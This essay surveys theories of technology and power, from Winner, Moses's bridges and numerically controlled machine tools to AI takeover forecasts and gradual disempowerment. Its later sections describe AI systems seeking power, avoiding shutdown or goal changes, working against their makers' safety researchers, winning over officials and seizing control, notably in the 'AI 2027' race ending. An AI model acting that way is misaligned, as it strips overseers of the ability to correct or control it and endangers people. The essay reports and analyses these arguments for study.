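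### Winner and the adjustment of ends to means

Winner took Ellul and Mumford seriously, but he paid more attention to how people lose control. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for adjusting human ends to match the character of the available means. He argued that organisations which run large technical systems often do this, although people usually suppose that they choose a goal and then find a tool for it. These organisations try to control their markets and influence the officials who regulate them. They look for new missions that suit their existing equipment, encourage the needs they serve, and sometimes find or create a crisis that justifies expansion.

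Samuel Insull's search for daytime customers in Chicago is a mild example of reverse adaptation, since he already owned the generators. The customers also gained, so reverse adaptation is not always harmful. But because of it, the size of a market at a given moment is weak evidence of what people wanted beforehand. The idea is easier to test than Ellul's, because a historian can check whether a company lobbied, advertised or changed its mission.

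In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", Winner asked whether technologies require particular kinds of authority. He distinguished technologies that strictly require a kind of authority from those that are only strongly compatible with one. His example of a strict requirement was the atomic bomb, because an unauthorised explosion would be so destructive that any state with a bomb needs a rigid chain of command over it. Solar power seemed to him compatible with a decentralised society, though a large utility can own solar panels too. He also distinguished the order inside a technical system from the order of the society around it. A power station may need managers, but that doesn't mean the country needs an autocrat. Winner still worried that people who accept command at work as a practical necessity would come to regard democracy as impractical elsewhere.

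The essay also argues that when a technology does not require any particular order, several designs might work, and whoever picks one can settle a political dispute for decades. Winner's most famous example was a set of bridges.

### The low bridges of Long Island

Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's park and road building from the 1920s to the 1960s, built about 200 low overpasses across his Long Island parkways. Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep out buses, and so keep poor and black New Yorkers away from places such as Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro's source was Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked closely with Moses. According to *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023), Shapiro said that Moses trusted concrete more than law because "you can't change a bridge after it's up."

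The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, doubted the story. American park authorities had kept commercial vehicles, including buses, off their parkways since the days of horse-drawn carriages. The only exception he knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies had won access after a long argument. Higher bridges would have cost much more, and visitors could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads. On this account, Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses out, because the rules already excluded them. Joerges still called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a structural racist, and accepted that he had vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach.

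The dispute resumed in 2021, when Pete Buttigieg, the American transportation secretary, repeated the story. Brasuell (2021), in *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, notes that Caro's only listed source for the order was Shapiro. History News Network's *Fact Check* quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson, who says that Caro is wrong and that the architect in charge of the bridges attributed their height to cost. It also reports that Thomas Campanella, a historian who had doubted the story, compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. In *Buttigieg's 'Systemic Racism' Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 bus schedule to Jones Beach and argues that low bridges do not prove a racial motive.

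Campanella's figures are evidence against the idea that Moses simply built what everyone else was building. But the claim about his motive still depends on one man's memory decades later, and the bridges clearly did not cut off the beach. Moses also had other means of exclusion, such as fares, which officials can cut much more easily than they can raise a bridge. He told the mayor in 1951 that the 80-cent one-way fare was sending low-income families to Coney Island instead.

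In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to his critics, Joerges (1999) explained that his case did not depend on what Moses intended. He doubted that any artefact has power in its material form, and located the power in the words of those who speak for it. A detail from Caro, which Ein Habar repeats, supports him well. New York law let county supervisors veto the location of highways but did not mention parkways, so Moses avoided the veto by calling his roads "parkways".

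Joerges nevertheless goes too far. In April 2018 a bus full of students hit one of the low overpasses, seriously injuring six people. The police said the driver was obviously unaware of the parkway system. The bridge stopped a bus that the rule had failed to stop, and it would keep stopping buses even if the state repealed the rule.

Winner's essay also describes a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cost more than $50,000 and was profitable only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not claim that anyone had plotted this, so his argument does not depend on bad intent either. Ein Habar's main subject, the interstate highways, is also stronger evidence than the bridges. Planners ran urban sections through mostly black and low-income districts because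 opposition there was weakest, and displaced about a million people.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

David Noble's history of automatic machine tools has an advantage over the example of Moses's bridges, because engineers built the alternatives. Historians must guess what Moses would have built if he had felt differently.

After the Second World War, American engineers had two main ideas for automating machine tools, which cut metal into parts. In record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, office staff turned the engineering drawing into numbers, and the machine followed instructions coded on a tape. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, emphasised that this moved planning and control from the shop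 floor to the office. General Electric's managers had just been through the strike of 1946, and Noble thought many managers wanted a technology that made them less dependent on machinists.

The US Air Force paid for a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Lecture notes on *Social Choice in Machine Design* put the military's spending on development at $62 million. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. The designers had expected programming to be trivial because they did not know how much of a machinist's skill was unwritten judgement.

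Meanwhile an inventor named Caruthers had built another alternative, the Specialmatic, which the machinist set up and programmed at the machine. According to Rough Type's *The politics of programming*, a trade magazine praised it, and manufacturers who used it did not have to pay separate programmers. It never sold widely. In his later book *Forces of Production*, Noble used this history to argue against the idea that technology develops on its own. Universities, the military and large corporations had shaped the machines, and their preferences determined which designs received money for improvement.

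The book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology. Noble acknowledged that record-playback had technical shortcomings at first. It also copied what a person could do by hand, while the Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that were extremely hard to cut by hand. The president of a tool-and-die firm objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that numerical control was the small job shop's tool. By then the technology had been in use for decades and electronics had become far cheaper, so the letter is better evidence of where numerical control ended up than of why the Air Force and large manufacturers backed it in the 1950s. It is still evidence against the idea that the technology could serve only big companies.

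Noble's own evidence also supports this conclusion. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, where the union had won a say over new technology, machinists edited the programs of numerically controlled machines themselves. Managers in many American plants kept that work in the office. The machines were similar, and the practices differed mostly because of what each workforce could insist on. Numerical control therefore allowed closer management, which made it attractive to managers, but did not require it.

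### Who gets to shape a technology

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker turned this kind of finding into a general approach, the social construction of technology. In a 1984 article, they argued that an artefact has no single meaning at first. Different social groups see different problems in it and want different solutions, and the design settles only when the groups that matter consider their problems solved.

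Pinch and Bijker's main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and dangerous, while women and older riders saw a machine that threw people over the handlebars. Some cyclists saw the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Racers thought it was ugly until it began to win races and so solved a problem they cared about, which was speed. After about two decades, most people agreed that a bicycle had two fairly small wheels, a chain to the back wheel and air-filled tyres. Pinch and Bijker say that historians need to explain why this design succeeded, though it may look in hindsight as if it was always the best one. Likewise, the later success of numerical control does not prove that it was better than its rivals in 1950.

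In his 1993 reply, as *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* summarises it, Winner objected that anyone who tells the social history of a machine has to decide whose interests are relevant, and may explain the machine's origins in detail without examining what it does to people. He was especially concerned about people who have no say in a design but live with the result. A study of the disputes over a design omits them because they were excluded from those disputes. He also thought that researchers should notice which possibilities were never discussed.

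Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle does include women who could hardly ride the high-wheeler, and even people who hated bicycles. But manufacturers had a reason to listen to women, who might buy a safer machine. The farm workers who lost their jobs to the tomato harvester were not potential customers. To include them, a historian has to start with the machine's consequences and work backwards, which is closer to Winner's method.

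Winner wanted citizens to take part in shaping technologies before the consequences arrived. In *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, a 2020 speech, Winner (2021) recalled meetings at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on new technologies from the 1970s until 1995. Experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables, surrounded by observers, often from businesses, who generally wanted Congress to leave profitable projects alone. Proposals to include ordinary citizens never got far, and the Republicans who won Congress in 1994 ended the office's funding. Winner proposed reviving the office with a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts, perhaps chosen by lot, which would give some of the people now excluded a hearing but not a veto.

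### Requirements that people create

Engels is right that some technologies require hierarchy, but only in a limited class of cases. Where a delay or a single mistake could kill many people, somebody needs the authority to decide at once. Winner's example of the bomb is one such case. Even then, the hierarchy can take different forms. American bombs carry electronic locks that need a code from higher command, while Britain has relied on the discipline of submarine crews who can launch without one. For most other machines, the constructivists are right that more than one arrangement would work, as Kongsberg shows.

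These accounts are less convincing about what happens after a firm chooses a technology. A factory can come to need a hierarchy that the technology at first merely suited. A firm that adopts office programming in 1950 may stop training machinists, and the skilled ones retire. Toolmakers stop improving the designs that depended on skilled machinists. By 1970 the firm's managers can truthfully say that production would stop without the programming office, because nobody on the shop floor knows how to do the work any more.

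## Forecasts of takeover from growing capability

The looms, dynamos and machine tools of earlier revolutions had no aims of their own, so the power they brought always went to people and organisations. Forecasters of takeover expect AI systems, by contrast, to make plans and eventually become able to carry them out whether or not their owners agree.

### Machines that design machines

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Good was hopeful and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought people would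 never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay presented a darker outlook. Vinge argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023, though he also wrote that he would be surprised if it came after 2030.

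Good's argument has a gap, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its extra intelligence to improve itself. He took human evolution as a sign that these returns need not shrink quickly, since human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same parts, yet people can do vastly more. But people also learn from one another over generations, so brain design may explain less of the difference than he supposed.

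Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same question as a ratio. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. The effort grows slowly while people supply it, but once the system supplies most of it, the effort rises with the system's intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant, but only linearly if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, because the greater difficulty offsets the greater effort.

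### What a lead is worth

Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level a takeoff, and he thinks its speed determines how much a lead matters. If a takeoff lasted decades, rivals would have time to copy the leader, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and several projects would probably arrive more or less together. If it lasted days or weeks, a project six months ahead could complete its takeoff before the next project began one. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.

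One objection to forecasts of AI takeover is that the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. It proposed international control of nuclear technology, the Soviet Union refused, and the monopoly ended. Bostrom replies that human governments hold back for reasons that may not apply to an AI. Their leaders have scruples, cannot be sure a bid for domination would succeed, and need other people to carry out their orders.

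Another, simpler explanation is that the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, while the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. A monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon was not enough for a takeover, so an AI project would probably need a lead in much more than AI.

### Why an AI might seek power

An AI with a huge lead is dangerous only if it, or its owner, uses the lead against other people. Bostrom expects an AI to do so even without malice. He argues that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, because skill at reaching goals does not determine what those goals are. But some things are useful for very different final goals. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make steel would both do better with more computers, energy and money. Both would fail if somebody switched them off or changed their goals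 before they finished. They therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid interference, even though nobody gave them those aims.

This argument shows that power is useful for most goals, but not how much power a particular system would seek. A system that has to book a flight by this evening gains very little from owning a power station. The argument applies best to systems that pursue open-ended aims over long periods, such as an AI that runs a research programme.

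Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that companies cannot reliably give an AI safe goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and this can leave it with aims quite different from the ones they wanted. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no energy in them. It argues that a superintelligence with equally odd preferences would have no particular use for people and would take the resources they need to live.

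Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone can foresee how an AI would win against humanity. They compare this to a beginner playing the best chess program, who can predict the result but not the moves. The comparison favours the AI because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI would start without an army, factories or legal rights. A strong human player can beat any chess program that starts far enough behind. They answer that an AI able to persuade people, earn money and invent new technology would not stay behind for long.

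They also think people will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a method that worked on weaker systems would face its first real test on a system strong enough to resist correction. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, with governments monitoring large collections of advanced chips.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers the book's thesis "extremely incorrect". Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Bostrom had packaged arguments Yudkowsky and others had been making for years. The two books are therefore closer to one case than to two independent ones.

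### The story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns these abstract steps into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of progress on algorithms | Events outside the laboratory |
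|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal | Rivals match OpenBrain's previous model |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Only a few dozen American officials know what it can do |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | China has just stolen Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times | The White House concentrates on winning the race |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | DeepCent is two months behind |

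A speed of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in three months without AI. Only about half of past progress came from better algorithms, and the rest from more computing power, so the forecast treats a fourfold speed-up in algorithms as roughly a twofold speed-up overall. The forecast also allows for bottlenecks, so in March 2027 OpenBrain's AI programmers only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, even though they are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person.

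Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it is "misaligned", meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. OpenBrain's safety researchers find circumstantial evidence that it is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

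In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals, and reaches a deal with its Chinese counterpart at humanity's expense. Robots fill special economic zones with factories, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

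In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, finds enough evidence to shut down Agent-4, and builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President gives it most of the computing power of its American rivals. People keep control, but it is mainly the committee's members who decide humanity's future.

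### How a speed-up compounds

The later events in both endings depend on research speeding up very quickly. To see what this requires, suppose AI already doubles the speed of a company's research. If nothing else changes, the company makes two years' progress in a year. Now suppose the work done in each quarter also changes the speed of research in the next.

| Change in speed each quarter | Speed in the four quarters | Progress after one year |
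|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 2, 1.6, 1.3, 1.0 | 1.5 years' worth |
| Stays the same | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 years' worth |
| Rises by half | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 4.1 years' worth |
| Doubles | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 7.5 years' worth |

The last column is the average of the four speeds. Starting at 3 instead of 2 would raise every total by half. How the speed changes from quarter to quarter matters much more, especially over longer periods. After two years, the company with constant speed has made four years' progress, while the company whose speed doubles every quarter has made about 128.

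In *AI 2027*, the speed of research rises from 3 to 50 between January and September 2027, so it nearly triples every quarter. The scenario therefore depends mainly on the assumption that each improvement keeps speeding up the next one. That assumption would fail if research came to depend on something that AI could not speed up much, such as chip supply or the time an experiment takes. Kokotajlo and colleagues include such a bottleneck, since Agent-4 is short of computing power for its experiments. They assume that it makes research slower than it would otherwise be but does not stop the acceleration.

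### How the authors have changed their dates

The title *AI 2027* made the forecast look more precise than it was. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but it gives people specific claims to examine. When the group began writing, the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave an event an even chance of happening. Kokotajlo and colleagues clarified in a November 2025 note that, by publication, 2027 was their most likely year but not their median.

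They have since revised their dates in both directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate this date. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that the remainder would double every 5 months, and that the automated coder would arrive at a factor of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date in spring 2028. With a doubling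 time of 3.6 months, which the AI Futures Project derived from surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic, it would take only 15 months. Raising the required factor from 20 to 32 would add less than four months, so the date again depends mostly on the growth rate.

In November the group moved its dates much closer. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expected the arrival in 2027 of a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would choose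 over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he also reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objected that AI at OpenAI and Google was handling much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts implied.

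A revision this large, made mostly because of one report, shows how sensitive the dates are. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at under 4 percent. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the evidence for the compounding.

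### What institutions decide in the scenario

Politics plays a large part in the *AI 2027* scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, describes a government that draws AI companies in, much as it does defence contractors. In the story, China nationalises its AI research and steals an American model. Rivals of the AI company OpenBrain ask for regulations to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. According to a note in the scenario, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop the company. Most Americans dislike OpenBrain, and some protest in Washington.

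For most of the story, these people and institutions decide who builds the most advanced AI and how hastily, but not whether anyone builds it. The race with China is the main reason for haste. Safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4, but their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind.

The committee's vote is a big exception. *AI 2027* has two endings, human survival and extinction, which diverge only because two of the committee's ten members vote differently. Institutions therefore matter a great deal in the scenario, but only until the AI is too strong for them.

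The authors place that moment surprisingly early, calling December 2027 probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI does not yet have a robot workforce or an army of its own, and people could still switch it off, but officials who talk to it for hours every day have come to trust it. The forecast that people will lose control therefore depends on predictions about how officials will behave as well as what AI can do.

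The AI Futures Project's predictions about society have not done very well so far. When the group graded *AI 2027* in August 2026, it estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. But the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, as it had by then in the scenario, and the group's largest error was about how important the public would consider AI. These are only two errors, and the group thinks it may have chosen a poor measure of public concern. Still, both were about how societies respond, which the group modelled in the least detail.

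Since August the group has also made clear that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group treats policy as a delay to those dates. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone the superhuman AI researcher by about two months. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

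Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He therefore thinks political choices could change the outcome, but he leaves them out of the forecast, partly to show what he expects to happen without them.

### Bostrom on groups and rival powers

Bostrom's book gives societies more attention. One form of superintelligence it describes is collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system. Companies, scientific communities and humanity as a whole are already collective intelligences to some extent, and they become more capable when they add members or when their members communicate and organise better. But Bostrom thought that existing groups would need to improve enormously to become superintelligent, and that machines had much more room to improve. He also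 thought that a group whose members became integrated closely enough might turn into a single mind, so he treated collectives partly as a route to a powerful individual agent.

Bostrom also considered outcomes in which no project gains a decisive lead and many powers coexist, but he did not find them especially reassuring. If companies could copy digital workers cheaply, competition could push wages below what a person needs to live on. He compared human workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them. People who owned capital might still live well. A world of many powers might also be temporary, since one power could pull ahead later or several could unite by treaty.

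### Why a capable agent might escape its limits

People who hold the capability-centred view give institutions a small role because they think a sufficiently capable agent could work around or replace them. Courts, markets and elections restrain powerful people partly because those people need others to fight, work, pay or obey. An AI that could do all this itself would not have to bargain for it. If it were also much more persuasive than any human, it could win over the people who run an institution and leave the institution standing. This happens in the race ending, where leaders and managers keep doing their jobs, but only as a charade.

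This argument is hard to fault for an agent that can already do everything. It is weaker for the period when the AI is brilliant at research but still needs people for physical work. In *AI 2027*, the AI of 2028 directs construction workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, and it could not build its first factories without them. The workers could refuse, but they take the job for the very high pay and a share in the business.

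## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Ordinary people have a good deal of influence because companies and governments need their work. The construction workers in *AI 2027*, for example, could have delayed the AI's factories by staying at home. In gradual disempowerment, people lose this influence as AI takes over their work. This requires neither a rebellious AI nor a sudden jump in capability, so it could happen even if every forecast of takeover is wrong.

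### Forerunners

Writers on AI risk used to divide harms into misuse, where somebody uses AI for bad ends, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, where a technology changes incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. One of their examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. A more careful engineer would have faced the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that changing such situations often requires collective action, which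 is especially difficult between countries because no authority stands above them.

Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe that comes from measurement. As Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, pointed out, it is easier to persuade a voter than to help him work out which candidate would bring about the society he wants. A campaign can test its slogans by trial and error, but it cannot test the second task that way. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Police forces might learn to reduce complaints rather than crime, and companies to raise profits by manipulating customers. People would notice and improve the measures for a while, until the system became too complex for them to correct without more AI. Christiano expected no clear moment at which everyone agreed that things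 had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. (The second half of the essay is closer to a takeover story, with AI systems that seek influence for themselves.)

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, was interested in processes that continue regardless of which agents perform each part. Wars and economies are examples. If a firm leaves a profitable trade, another usually takes its customers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) described several scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In the best known, the "production web", companies automate their management to make deals faster, and then prefer to deal with other automated companies. Eventually they supply one another with everything they need and have no commercial reason to look after people, while their factories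 use up farmland and drinking water. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* links Critch's processes to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) challenged the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that such a catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh called this the decisive view and proposed an accumulative view alongside it. On the accumulative view, harms that researchers usually treat as ethical or social policy issues, such as the erosion of political institutions, can add up and weaken society until a shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's account still ends with a collapse, whereas in gradual disempowerment people may lose their influence over the economy while it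 is booming.

### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned these concerns into an argument with six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them this way explicitly, through actions such as voting, and implicitly, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
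3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

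In their first claim, Kulveit and colleagues say only that present societies satisfy people's wants to some degree, not that these societies are just. The sixth claim is the boldest, and it does not follow automatically from the others, since people might lose most of their economic influence and still have governments that protect them. In July 2025 Kulveit and colleagues published a shorter version at a leading machine learning conference as a position paper, meaning a paper that argues for a view.

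### Explicit and implicit control

People exercise explicit control when they deliberately try to change what an institution does, for example by voting, going on strike, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they dislike.

Implicit control comes from institutions' need for human work. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas help to supply it, mostly for their own benefit, and the customer can pay because he does something useful for somebody else. None of them has to care about the customer for the coffee to arrive. This is control only in a loose sense, because nobody directs the process. It is easy to overlook for the same reason, and because nobody has ever lived in an economy without it.

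The two kinds overlap. A strike is deliberate, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Even an election depends on officials, police and soldiers to carry out the result. If machines did all of that work, citizens could still vote, but they would have to rely on whoever directs the machines to honour the result.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output. People are therefore on both sides of most transactions. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually do nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

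Firms have several reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions. A rival that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may also make decisions faster. Expectations can speed up the switch, because students who think AI will soon do a job may not train for it, and employers who can't find trained people will then have to use AI. Something similar could happen to the factories that stopped training machinists, although the machinists were replaced by people in a programming office.

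This part of the argument depends on how capable AI becomes. If people remained better than AI at a large share of valuable work, employers would still need them, and people would keep their implicit control. Although gradual disempowerment is a systemic account, it assumes that AI will become almost as broadly capable as forecasters of takeover expect. It differs from their forecasts mainly in not requiring this to happen quickly or inside one company.

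Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas and habits, and those that ruin their followers tend to disappear along with them. This protection is weak, as the history of harmful ideologies shows, but it has set some limit on harmful ideas. If AI systems came to write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing people any good. AI could also test millions of variants of a story or slogan and find the most addictive ones before people learned to resist them.

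Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot began to call itself Sydney and behave in a volatile, sometimes hostile way. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so companies trained later models on text that included Sydney. A few lines of instructions could then produce similar behaviour in a model from Meta. But users and journalists did much to spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so the episode is poor evidence that machine culture can sustain itself without people.

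Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous of the three systems because people would not notice their loss of influence. People know when they cannot find work, but they may be perfectly content after their tastes and values have gradually changed. This is plausible but hard to test, because people could be content whether culture had been captured or nothing was wrong. Sahoo proposes an index that would include the share of widely consumed works made mainly by people and the share of distribution decisions that people make. Governments could track these figures without asking whether anyone minded, but the figures would measure only whether AI had replaced people, not whether it had harmed them.

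States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator must avoid antagonising soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could supply the revenue, administration and force instead. They cite states that live on oil income as a partial precedent. Governments would have reasons to accept the change, since rival states might gain an advantage by going first, and AI officials would not take bribes or build up a following of their own. Parliaments might still vote while ministers relied on AI to draft laws, explain them and recommend which to pass.

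### Why one system may not correct another

Societies have ways of dealing with this kind of problem. Governments regulate companies, voters remove governments, and campaigners change what voters think. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these checks might fail.

Influence between systems can serve any purpose, including harmful ones. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes to smoking. Governments eventually corrected this by taxing cigarettes and restricting advertising, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40 percent in the mid-1960s to about 12 percent in the early 2020s. But the correction came too late for millions of smokers. If AI companies gained influence much faster than tobacco companies did, a response that took half a century would be of little use.

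Another reason is that fixing one system can put too much strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people now depend on the state for income while the state no longer depends on their work or taxes, which shifts economic leverage from citizens to the state. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI by deciding what may circulate gains power over what they know. Giving voters more direct power over the government doesn't escape the problem either, because AI may be shaping what they want.

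Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the argument but puts less weight on taxes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz argues that people's influence rests more on their ability to rebel or stop working. On that view, a state could not restore the old relationship just by taxing its citizens more, because it could do without the people as well as their money.

The third reason is that similar incentives operate across society at the same time. AI companies lobby against some regulation to protect future profits, states compete over AI for economic and military advantage, and some people who have close relationships with AI systems campaign for those relationships to be accepted. None of them has to want humanity to lose influence. Checks and balances work best when a sound institution can correct a failing one, but in this case all the institutions may weaken together.

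### An illustrative economy

People could become richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy's inflation-adjusted income grows from 100 to 1,000 while the population stays the same and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 percent. The government taxes all income at 20 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 900 |
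| Tax from wages | 12 | 20 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 180 |

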